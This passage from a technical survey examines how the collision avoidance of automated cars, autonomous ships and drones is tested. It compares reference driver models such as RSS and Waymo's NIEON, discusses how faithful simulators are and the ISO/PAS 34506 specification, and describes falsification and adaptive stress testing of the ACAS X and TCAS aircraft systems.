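where b_lat is the rate at which the other car can stop its sideways movement. With b_lat at 0.8 m/s², this is about 1.4 meters. The sideways gap shrinks to that after 0.325 seconds, and the automated car must be braking 0.75 seconds later.

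Applying the fuzzy model's gradual build-up of braking to RSS as well, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Braking starts after | Gap at that moment | Full braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful-driver model | 1.53 s | 6.3 m | 7.6 m/s² | Collision at 11 km/h |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0.75 s | 12.8 m | 4 to 6 m/s² | Avoided by at least 2.8 m |
| RSS | 1.08 s | 10.0 m | 6 m/s² | Avoided by 2.3 m |

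The careful-driver model brakes hardest but is the only one to crash, because it starts braking last. RSS is also sensitive to its settings. With b_min at 4 m/s², the cars would miss each other by 6 centimeters.

RSS separates conduct from outcome more clearly than the two UN models do. Because the car that cut in created the danger, an automated car that made the required response would not be to blame for a crash. If it responded late, it would have broken the rule even if it avoided a crash.

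### Waymo's always-attentive driver

A robotaxi in a city needs to be tested on more than cut-ins, cut-outs and braking lead vehicles, because it also meets cyclists, scooters and pedestrians. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Kusano and his co-authors note that no such person exists, since every driver looks away from the road at times.

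Where the careful-driver model has a fixed delay, NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the surprise unfolds:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until it is fully apparent, so drivers respond faster to a sudden event than to a gradual one. Waymo fitted the line to recordings of human drivers and can make the standard stricter by lowering the intercept. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the maneuver with the best outcome, which no real driver can do.

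To choose scenarios, engineers listed combinations of road users, positions, maneuvers and traffic controls, removed those that could not produce a conflict, and checked the rest against crash databases and driving recordings. They tested only the responder role, in which another road user makes the surprising move. When Waymo expanded from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the engineers kept the common scenarios and added ones typical of dense streets, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd or jumping from the back of a delivery truck.

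A scenario that NIEON always passes or always fails does little to separate good performance from bad. The engineers therefore varied NIEON's response time and checked whether its failure rate changed significantly within each group of scenarios. If the rate did not change significantly, they added scenarios to that group.

The San Francisco and Phoenix set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48 percent of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users as a whole, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on two counts:

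- collisions, excluding those in which the car was stationary or was hit only from behind;
- serious injury events, in which the estimated probability of a serious injury reached 5 percent for a collision between vehicles, 1.5 percent for a child pedestrian, or 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Kusano and colleagues report that the software met both criteria but don't give the number of collisions, so a reader can't tell by how much. They also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver took over on the road. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these collisions, about a quarter, and the engineers added new scenarios.

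The tested car's behavior can also change the reference model's result. One software release braked earlier for crossing pedestrians, whereas the previous release had passed close by them, and this led to more simulated collisions. But the new behavior also changed the time at which NIEON began its maneuver, so the car's performance relative to NIEON changed little. The software still met the criteria, and Waymo accepted the change because the new behavior was more cautious.

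### Results since then

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published comparison of Waymo's software with NIEON. The paper simulates 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler. It appeared in April 2026, but its results date from 2022 and describe much older software.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
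|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence on its own. The injury result is more consistent, because the software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every case.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("reference driver"), a successor to NIEON. NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts, whereas ReD also models how the driver's beliefs change and which maneuver the driver picks. ReD builds on research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). The simulated driver in that paper repeatedly predicts several possible paths for the other vehicle and at first favors those that obey traffic norms. A measure of surprise accumulates if events depart from what the driver expected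 and wanted, and the driver chooses a new plan when it reaches a threshold.

Schumann and his co-authors set the model's parameters by hand to match human behavior in two situations: a lead vehicle braking and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. They report that, with the same parameters, the model also closely reproduced human behavior in a third situation, where a car fails to yield at an intersection. When the lead vehicle braked, the model typically only braked at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds, but it braked and steered at 25 m/s with a gap of 1 second.

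Waymo describes ReD as fully automated and potentially usable on thousands of scenarios. The research version still needed people to select the relevant traffic norms for each situation, so three situations are limited evidence that it can be used at that scale. Waymo's announcement includes no results comparing the company's software with ReD.

### Too lenient or too strict

A model fitted to human drivers reproduces their limits. If it is fitted through the middle of the data, it responds more slowly than about half of the attentive drivers in that data, so a car that only matches the model may be worse than a good driver.

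Olleja and colleagues tested this for the UN models. They took 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in, all from SHRP2, the US study of instrumented cars. They replaced the real driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have been crashes.

| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
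| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

None of the real drivers crashed. This is partly because the researchers had selected near-crashes, but the selection probably had little effect, since only 3 of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also think these drivers were about average or somewhat riskier, so a careful driver should have braked even earlier. The careful-driver model therefore appears too lenient in sudden cut-ins.

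In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. With the dimensions used above, a car crossing at 2 m/s overlaps the automated car's path 0.66 seconds after it passes the wandering limit, but the model takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. NIEON's variable response time partly addresses this problem.

The fuzzy model has the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. This behavior follows from the formulas. At the speeds in the example, suppose a car 50 meters ahead drifts toward the lane line at 0.25 m/s, as cars often do without changing lanes. The lateral check detects a risk, PFS is 1, and the model requires braking of 4 m/s², though few competent drivers would brake that hard for a drifting car.

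Olleja and colleagues explain how this could make a test unfair. If the other car drifts slightly and then cuts in suddenly, the fuzzy model may avoid the crash only because it had already braked for the drift. The test would then classify the crash as preventable, even though no careful human would have prevented it. This errs on the side of safety, but the test no longer measures what it was meant to measure under the regulation. Annex 3 doesn't specify which model prevails when the models disagree, as they do in the worked example.

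*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the way testers choose a scenario's parameters affects the result, as well as the driver model. The size of that effect depends on the driver model and the pass criteria.

### Crashes that only a machine could avoid

An automated car can watch in every direction and react faster than a person, so "a human would have crashed too" can be a poor excuse. Regulation 157 partly reflects this. Under Annex 3, systems are expected to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards, and the main text requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The direct rule for cut-ins shows how to make such a duty exact. Few situations have rules of that kind, and in the rest a tester would have to work out what the particular car could have done, which is harder than running a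 standard driver model.

Waymo's test design has a related gap. Kusano and colleagues see little use in adding many scenarios where NIEON cannot avoid a collision, because they expect the software to have the same outcome. But in the Chandler reconstructions, the software prevented two more collisions than NIEON did. A test set with few scenarios that NIEON fails can show that the software matches an attentive human, but it will understate how much better a machine could do, and a later release could lose some of that advantage and still pass.

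### Staying out of the conflict

All these tests start after another road user has created a danger. Scanlon and his co-authors distinguish avoiding a collision from avoiding the conflict that leads to it, and their study measured only collision avoidance. A good driver also avoids conflicts, for example by slowing down beside a row of parked cars before anyone steps out.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

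Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, planned to investigate the separate question of whether the car had used appropriate caution in a school zone. The car reacted fast, but it only slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the collision. Under constant braking over a fixed distance, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds stays the same. Since √(17² − 6²) = 15.9, a car going just under 16 mph, little more than 1 mph slower, would have stopped in time if it had braked at the same spot and with the same force.

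A crash-based standard also misses illegal driving that happens to hurt nobody. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that federal investigators were examining cases in Austin, Texas, in which Waymo cars passed school buses or failed to stop fully for them while children were getting on or off.

Waymo replies that these tests are one of several methods it uses, including simulations of ordinary driving and a separate analysis of hazards. ReD builds on an earlier model of how drivers deal with blocked views, and it can in principle represent a driver who slows down in anticipation. But the three situations in the published research are all sudden conflicts, so they don't test that ability. Regulation 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour" toward pedestrians and cars cutting in, but it doesn't define this with a number that a program could check.

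Crash rates do reflect how well a car avoids getting into conflicts. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Crash rates are better evidence of overall safety than a comparison with a simulated driver, but they are available only after the cars have driven many miles in traffic, which is too late to decide whether a new release should go on the road.

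## Running the scenarios and trusting the simulator

Before a new controller goes into traffic, developers run it through encounters in a simulator. Learned controllers now pass every case in some fixed sets of encounters, but they still collide often when tested against recorded port traffic. The reliability of any simulated pass also depends on how closely the simulator matches real craft and traffic.

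### A tanker on the Imazu cases

The controller in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* steers a simulated tanker at constant engine power. Every three seconds it moves the rudder 5 degrees left, 5 degrees right or not at all. The reward favors progress toward the goal and a heading toward it. It penalizes collision risk, left turns when another ship approaches head-on or crosses from the right, and steering when there is little risk.

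Training took 10 million steps, nearly a year of simulated sailing. Each episode contained up to three other ships. For each ship, the program drew an encounter type at random and placed the ship so that it would meet the tanker after 19 to 25 minutes if neither vessel steered.

The trained controller then ran the 22 Imazu cases and 24 single-ship cases, in which the other ship's course differed by about 14 degrees from one case to the next. The tanker had to come within 960 meters of its goal without another ship entering its safety zone, and it did so in all 46 runs. Two conventional planners did worse on the Imazu cases. With an artificial potential field planner, which treats the goal as attracting the ship and other ships as repelling it, the tanker collided in cases 19 and 21. With a velocity-obstacle planner, which rules out any velocity that would cause a collision if the other ship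 kept going straight, it generally avoided collisions but passed ahead of other ships in cases 4, 6 and 13.

These results describe outcomes, and the controller's conduct is harder to judge. In case 4, the tanker is the stand-on ship, but the controller turned right, as it also did in cases 10, 11, 13 and 16. Whether this complied with Rule 17 depends on when the tanker turned, which the success criterion doesn't take into account. The study also repeated the training 15 times and found that rewards were stable, but it tested only the network from the original training run on the encounters.

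*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) used fewer encounter types and more repetitions. A ship steered by the learned controller met another vessel approaching head-on, crossing from the right, or crossing from the left, with 100 slightly varied runs of each encounter. It avoided the other vessel as the rules require in all 300 runs. According to the paper, nothing guarantees the same behavior in more complex scenarios.

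### Unmanned aircraft that must return to their route

In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) noted that deep reinforcement learning had not matched existing aircraft collision avoidance systems. They improved a learned system by using an optimizer to tune its parameters.

By July 2026, a learned controller had performed about as well as a conventional method on a related task. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for UAS Conflict-Avoidance Maneuvers with Flight-Path Recapture* (2026) trains neural networks to keep an unmanned aircraft well clear of an intruder and then return it to its planned route. An aircraft needs to do this by itself when it flies autonomously or when the radio link to its remote pilot fails.

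The study compares the networks with a heuristic path-stretch algorithm, which lengthens the route with a detour. For example, an aircraft might fly 2 nautical miles at 30 degrees to its route and then 2 miles back at the same angle. This would take it 1 mile off the route and add about half a mile to the flight, or roughly 20 seconds at 100 knots. A good maneuver keeps enough separation while adding as little distance and time as possible.

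The networks were trained on encounters with one intruder at a time. Their separation and efficiency differed only slightly from the heuristic's, but they produced one maneuver that the heuristic, as written, cannot. This is a modest argument for putting a network on the aircraft. Engineers could add a useful maneuver to the heuristic, and a reviewer can read the heuristic's steps.

The mix of speeds in the test set matters for any such comparison. *Route-Recapturing State-Based Horizontal Maneuver Strategy for Automated Detect-and-Avoid* (Wu, 2024) tested a maneuver strategy for NASA that also accounts for returning to the route. The strategy worked better for faster ownships, while slower ones could not avoid some conflicts with fast intruders. A test set with only fast ownships would not have shown these failures.

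In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained one drone controller with random errors in the observed positions of other aircraft and another without them. Both lost separation less often than a conventional method, and training with the errors made little difference. The learned controllers mostly changed speed and stayed on course, which resolves a conflict but would fail a test whose expected maneuver is a right turn.

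### A driving network without traffic in its input

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues tested a deliberately simple learned driving policy on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded human driving. The network received the center line of its route and the car's own recent motion, but nothing about other road users.

In an open-loop check, which compares the planned path with the path the human driver took, this network scored 86 out of 100 and a rule-based planner scored 42. Each planner then drove in simulation among cars that reacted to it, and was scored on collisions, progress and comfort. In this test the network scored 54 and the rule-based planner scored 92.

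The network could match most recorded driving from the shape of the road and its own speed, because most ordinary driving involves no conflict. Once in control, it had no information that would make it brake for a car ahead. Later learned planners that take in the surrounding traffic have scored much higher on the same benchmark. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a reason to judge learned ship controllers on whole trajectories too, since a model can stay close to a recorded track on average and still miss its destination or hit something.

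### Tests that resemble the training

A test case can differ in its details from every training episode and still test nothing outside the range that training covered. Most of the tanker's training episodes matched the Imazu cases in encounter types and number of ships, and used the same tanker, engine power and calm sea. The exact Imazu positions probably never came up in training, but similar ones must have. The 22 passes are good evidence that the training worked within the range it covered, but little evidence of how the controller would handle a fourth ship or a strong current.

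The overlap is greater in Cui, Zeng and colleagues' *Sim2Sea* (2026), which trains and tests a boat's controller on the same two maps. One shows a stretch of coast and the other a port with a narrow entrance, each 2 kilometers square. A filter removes any of the 18 possible headings that would soon lead to a collision, and the controller chooses from the rest. Three obstacles stay in fixed places, and three others start at random points and follow random routes. A run succeeds if the boat reaches its goal in time without hitting anything.

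| Controller | Success on the coast map | Success on the port map |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Sea*, learned with the filter | 93% | 90% |
| Learned, with rewards for following the COLREGs | 83% | 77% |
| Learned, with rewards based on velocity obstacles | 77% | 47% |
| Velocity-obstacle planner, not learned | 70% | 67% |

The researchers trained each learned controller three times and ran ten tests per map with each version, so 93 percent is about 28 successes in 30. The comparison between methods is fair because they all used the same maps. But the results don't show how the controller would do in a third harbor, since it could have learned where these two coastlines are.

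Splitting the data by date is a stronger check. Pham and colleagues used 2024 position records from more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait, training on January to September and testing on October to December, which cont
ain more than 112,000 ship passages. In each episode, the learned model steers a ship from where its record begins toward its anchorage or its exit from the area. The ship must come within a set distance of that point, for example 100 meters, in the time allowed. A collision occurs when its hull overlaps another ship's.

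Learned policies could reach most destinations, but they collided in 20 to 45 percent of episodes. A safety layer that forecasts the movements of nearby ships and adjusts the model's actions cut this to between 1 and 3 percent. The tanker's perfect record came from a different controller in very different waters. One of the Singapore anchorage areas typically has 111 ships at rest, whereas an Imazu case has at most three other ships in open sea. A perfect Imazu score is therefore little evidence of how a controller would perform in a crowded port.

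Splitting the data by date keeps any one passage from appearing in both training and testing, but both sets still cover the same lanes and anchorages. Pham and colleagues also train a separate model for each region, so their results don't show how a model would do in an unfamiliar port. They recommend using the October data to choose among versions of a model and only the November and December data to test the chosen one. Without that separation, a developer who tries many versions and reports the best test score will tend to overstate how well the model performs.

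### Intruders that hold their course

Many simulated intruders travel in a straight line at constant speed. Müller and colleagues list six earlier reinforcement-learning studies of ships in which the traffic doesn't react, and three in which other learned controllers steer it.

An intruder that moves in a straight line makes the encounter easier, because the predicted point of closest approach is exactly right from the start. It also prevents an ordinary test of the stand-on duty. In Imazu case 4, the ship that should give way never does, so a tanker that correctly held its course to the end would be hit.

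Real pilots turn, especially at low altitude. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, describe constant velocity as the common assumption for predicting an intruder's path, and their rule-based avoidance system at Amazon Prime Air makes the same assumption. But they note that patrol helicopters and hobbyists' paramotors turn more often than aircraft cruising at high altitude. If an aircraft flying at 50 meters per second starts a turn of 3 degrees per second, it will be about 130 meters from its predicted position after ten seconds. The delivery drone may move only a few tens of meters from its route to avoid it.

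Replaying recorded traffic solves only part of the problem. Recorded ships turn, but like the ships in the Korean accident scenarios, they can't react to the controller. Some of the Singapore collisions may have happened because a replayed ship sailed into a space its crew would have seen was occupied. This can't explain many of the collisions in the anchorages, where most of the other ships are stationary.

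Intruders can also move less predictably or react to the ownship. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) trains a drone among crewed aircraft whose behavior is partly random, and reports consistent, collision-free trajectories. The rule-following intruder that Müller and colleagues use also reacts to the ownship. The tanker study calls straight-line traffic unrealistic and adds two tests in which every ship runs the same learned controller. Four ships in one test and eight in the other crossed a common point without colliding. But copies of one network behave alike, and here every ship turned right first, which a mixture of human crews might not do.

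| Test | Differs from training? | Do the other craft react? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker, Imazu cases | Hardly: same encounter types and numbers of ships | No |
| Tanker, eight ships | Yes: more ships, and ships that turn | Yes, as copies of the controller |
| *Sim2Sea*, simulated | Hardly: same maps, new obstacle routes | No |
| Singapore traffic | Partly: later months, same waters | Only ships that the model also steers |

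Of these tests, only the one with eight ships largely avoids both faults, and it is a single scenario.

### Where simulators go wrong

Even well-chosen encounters give misleading results if the simulated craft can do things that a real one can't. In the Singapore benchmark, the model's action is a change in position and heading over ten seconds. The benchmark loosely limits these changes, but its basic motion model doesn't enforce realistic acceleration or account for the forces of water on a hull. A simulated ship may therefore avoid a collision with a maneuver that no real ship of its size could perform.

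The traffic can be inaccurate too. The position reports in that dataset are about three minutes apart, and the simulator fills the gaps with straight lines. A ship at 10 knots travels about 930 meters in three minutes. If it turns steadily through 60 degrees in that time, its replayed position will be up to 120 meters from its real one. That is as long as many cargo ships, so a check for overlapping hulls could record a safe pass as a collision or miss a real collision.

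The tanker simulation uses a detailed model of the ship's movement but leaves out wind, waves and currents. Its position data is also free of the delays and gaps that affect real broadcasts between ships.

### Trials on a track and at sea

A physical trial includes effects that a simulator may omit, such as delayed steering, sensor errors and currents that push the boat sideways. But like the scripted flights for ACAS Xa, trials are expensive and usually leave out the most dangerous encounters, so testers use them mainly to check the simulator.

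In 2020, Fremont and colleagues published an early direct comparison of simulation and track tests, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a simulator to find safe and unsafe encounters between an automated car and a pedestrian, then repeated selected cases with a real car on a test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent were also safe on the track.

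A simulated pass that fails on the track, as about one in 15 did here, is more serious than a simulated failure that doesn't happen on the track, because the simulator has missed a hazard. A false failure mostly wastes the tester's time. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction and call missed hazards catastrophic.

In a newer trial, Cui and colleagues installed the *Sim2Sea* controller, which had trained only in simulation, on a full-sized, 17-ton unmanned vessel without further training. The vessel traveled at a fixed 10 knots, and the controller chose a new heading every second. The coastline and fixed obstacles were virtual, taken from the simulator's maps, while the other ships were real and appeared through their position broadcasts. An operator on board could take over at any time.

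The team compared three versions of the controller:

- The full version reached its goal smoothly and without collisions.
- A version that had trained without random variations in currents, sensor readings and commands followed an oscillating path.
- A version that used only the latest observation, without any history, steered erratically and collided.

Removing the history made training slower and less effective in simulation, but the effect was much more serious at sea, where the controller could not handle the boat's inertia. Virtual obstacles were useful in the sea tests because a bad controller could hit them without doing damage.

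The trial is good evidence that a controller can transfer from simulation to a real boat, but weaker evidence about safety in encounters. Cui and colleagues show the boat's paths but don't give the number of trials or score compliance with the COLREGs. The virtual coastlines also came from the training maps, so the sea trial overlapped with training, as the simulated tests did.

### Measuring risk estimation fidelity

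A simulator can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity, which compares two estimates of the probability that a randomly chosen scenario ends in failure. One estimate, θ̂ʳ, comes from real tests and the other, θ̂ˢ, from simulation. The simulator meets the standard if

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. The two estimates can differ because either sample is small or because the simulator itself is biased. More data reduces the sampling error, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

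The worked example uses invented numbers and counts near-misses as failures. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The tolerance is 2 percentage points, and the required confidence is 95 percent.

The rates differ by only 1.15 points, which is within the tolerance, but both are uncertain. The variance of the difference is

(0.034 × 0.966) / 500 + (0.0225 × 0.9775) / 2,000 = 0.0000657 + 0.0000110

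so its standard deviation is about 0.0088. If the difference follows a normal distribution with that spread, the probability that it lies within the tolerance is about 0.83. The simulator fails.

The example continues with more simulation and then with an improved simulator:

| Simulated tests | Near-miss rate | Probability of being within 2 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 near-misses in 2,000 | 2.25% | 0.83 | Fails |
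| 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 0.91 | Fails |
| 58 in 2,000, improved simulator | 2.9% | Just over 0.95 | Passes |

Running more simulations helps less than it appears to in the second row. The probability rose mainly because the additional runs happened to have a higher near-miss rate. If the rate had stayed at 2.25 percent, 4,000 runs would have given a probability of 0.84, and an unlimited number would have given only 0.85. The 500 road scenarios account for 86 percent of the variance. With the two original rates and 2,000 simulated runs, the simulator would need about 2,100 road scenarios to pass.

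Once the improved simulator is certified in the example, 50,000 simulated scenarios produce 1,415 near-misses. This gives a narrow 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.7 to 3.0 percent, but only for the rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a real rate of about 1.8 to 5 percent. Zhao and colleagues say that applying the simulated result to the road requires further evidence, such as evidence about the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development.

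The measure is least useful for crashes, the failures that matter most, because they are so rare that a few hundred road scenarios will usually contain none. If the simulation also contains none, both estimates are zero, the formula gives zero variance, and the simulator passes with apparent certainty. Zhao and colleagues warn that the normal approximation breaks down when failures are rare, and that a small road sample may lead testers to accept a simulator that shares its inaccuracy. A fixed tolerance is also too coarse for rare events. Two percentage points is more than half of the 3.4 percent near-miss rate, and it would be meaningless for a crash rate of one in a million.

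Failure rates can also match between the simulator and the road when the failures themselves differ. A car might have most of its near-misses at junctions when driven on the road, but during lane changes in the simulator. An engineer who used the simulator to find faults would fix the wrong ones. Comparing individual scenarios, as Fremont and colleagues did, can reveal this mismatch.

### The 2026 standard for virtual testing

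Until recently, car makers and authorities had no internationally agreed method for deciding whether a simulator was good enough. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the release of ISO/PAS 34506. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Specialists from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work.

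The document sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment at three levels: how well it performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. Comparing simulated and real failure rates would provide evidence about performance. The development level corresponds to the additional evidence that Zhao and colleagues ask for, which matters most when failures are too rare to compare. How testers use the environment matters because a simulator that is accurate for highway cut-ins may predict pedestrian movement poorly.

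The specification supports but doesn't replace the requirements of UN Regulation No. 185, the new international regulation on automated driving, which requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. According to Highways News, the specification's principles are also meant to apply to autonomous ships and aircraft.

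## Searching for failures outside the fixed set

A fixed set covers only the encounters that someone chose in advance. Falsification searches for new encounters in which the controller fails. It varies the encounter's starting parameters and the intruder's moves to find a run whose robustness value is below zero, where robustness is the margin by which a run satisfies its specification. Unlike a fixed list or random sampling, falsification uses the result of each run to help choose the next one.

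### One crossing encounter, run by run

This example uses realistic settings from the ship study by Müller and colleagues. An ownship travels north at 7.5 m/s. The intruder starts 5 kilometers east and 6 kilometers north of it and heads west at 11 m/s. The ships must stay at least 1,800 meters apart, and an encounter begins when they would come closer than that within 420 seconds if both held course and speed.

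Because the intruder comes from the right, the ownship has to give way. If the encounter persists for 60 seconds, the ownship must have turned at least 20 degrees to the right at some moment between 60 and 135 seconds after the start. It must also be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 210 seconds.

The search repeats four steps:

1. The program proposes a sequence of accelerations and turns for the intruder. With two values for every 15 seconds of a 20-minute run, this takes 160 numbers.
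2. It simulates the run with the learned controller steering the ownship. Once a crossing begins, the intruder must hold course and speed, as the rules require.
3. It scores the run.
4. It uses the scores so far to propose new moves. It stops when it finds a violation, or after 320 runs.

A run without an encounter satisfies the rule without testing it, so the score has two cases:

score = M + ρ_in, if no encounter develops

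score = ρ_out, if one does

Here M is a large number, ρ_in measures how far the ships were from an encounter, and ρ_out measures how well the ownship did its duty. Minimizing the score first brings the ships into an encounter and then pushes the controller toward a violation.

Three runs of such a search might look like this:

| Intruder's move | Closest approach if the ownship holds course | Ownship's response | Result |
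|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed of 11 m/s | 2,140 m | None needed | No encounter |
| Brakes for 30 s, to 7.4 m/s | 690 m | Turns 45° right | Passes |
| Brakes for 15 s, to 9.2 m/s | 1,500 m | Turns 12° right | Fails, ρ_out = −9.3 s |

In the last run the ownship turns 8 degrees too little, which is 9.3 seconds of turning at its fastest rate. If the ownship turns a minute after the encounter begins, the ships still pass about 1,840 meters apart, just outside the limit.

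A grid with only two values for each of the 160 numbers would contain 2¹⁶⁰ cases, so the program needs an optimizer. Müller and his co-authors compare three. One, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution toward the candidates with the lowest scores. None needs access to the controller's internals, so a tester can use them on a network, a table or a set of written rules.

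### Breeding difficult encounters

Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Safety validation of sense and avoid algorithms using simulation and evolutionary search*, applied this idea early to the software that unmanned aircraft use to detect and avoid traffic. They simulated several aircraft flying under such software, defined each situation by a series of parameters, and used evolutionary search to guide the simulation toward challenging situations.

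A typical evolutionary search starts with a random population of encounters and scores each one, for example by how close the aircraft came. It keeps the most dangerous encounters, combines their parameters, makes small random changes and scores the results. A new encounter might take its intruder's bearing from one parent and its speed from another. Combining parameters can waste runs, because two encounters that each led to a near miss may produce one in which the aircraft stay far apart.

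In later work, Zou, Alexander and McDermid proposed using a genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary search, to test avoidance logic of the ACAS X type. They argue that such logic poses new challenges for safety assurance because a program generates it from a probabilistic model and a set of preferences. Engineers usually have some idea where rules they wrote by hand are weak, but they know less about the weaknesses of generated logic, so an automatic search is more useful there.

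### The most likely path to a failure

A search that only minimizes distance tends to find bizarre encounters, since almost any aircraft can hit another if its pilot tries hard enough. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner plays against the avoidance system by choosing the disturbances, such as the pilots' maneuvers, and collects these rewards:

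| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p(x \| s), where p is the probability density of disturbance x in state s |
| The run ends in a failure | A constant that is zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |

The learner uses the miss distance to judge which of two runs without a failure came closer to one. If the gap between the last two rewards is large enough, the learner looks first for any failure and then for a more likely one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total reward.

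For example, suppose one path to a collision consists of ten ordinary moves, each with a probability of 0.5. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −6.9. Another path has nine moves with a probability of 0.9 each and one violent swerve with a probability of 0.0001, for a total of −10.2. The learner favors the first path, which is about 25 times as likely as the second.

Lee and his co-authors tested prototypes of ACAS Xa. These prototypes were not neural networks, but the method would work the same way on one. The FAA supplied the software as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read, so they had the learner choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A seed fixes everything random that happens in the next second, and replaying a sequence of seeds returns the simulation to exactly the same situation.

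The learner used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. It returns more often to branches that produced high rewards, adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and finishes each run with random seeds. The starting positions for two aircraft came from a statistical model of US radar tracks. Both aircraft carried the system, the sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every advisory, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones.

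### What the search found in ACAS X and TCAS

The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of them. In a separate set of 100 three-aircraft encounters, it found NMACs in 25. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often aircraft would nearly collide in service. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no NMACs.

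Several failures depended on timing. In one, the system issued a climb advisory to a pilot, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The system reversed the advisory too late, and the NMAC happened 36 seconds into the encounter. A list that specified only starting positions and speeds would probably not include this case, because it depends on what both pilots do in those few seconds.

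The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in coordination. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to follow the same climb rate, so they approached each other horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it, but the search found it without prior information about it.

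The same team also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the learner for a failure in only one of them. They searched 2,700 starting encounters in each direction:

| Failure sought | NMACs found | Starting encounters that led to them |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid nuisance alerts, and some of its failures came from that delay when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advisory just before the aircraft crossed in altitude, which brought them back together. Comparing two systems this way is especially useful after an update, as a way to search for encounters that the old version handled and the new one does not.

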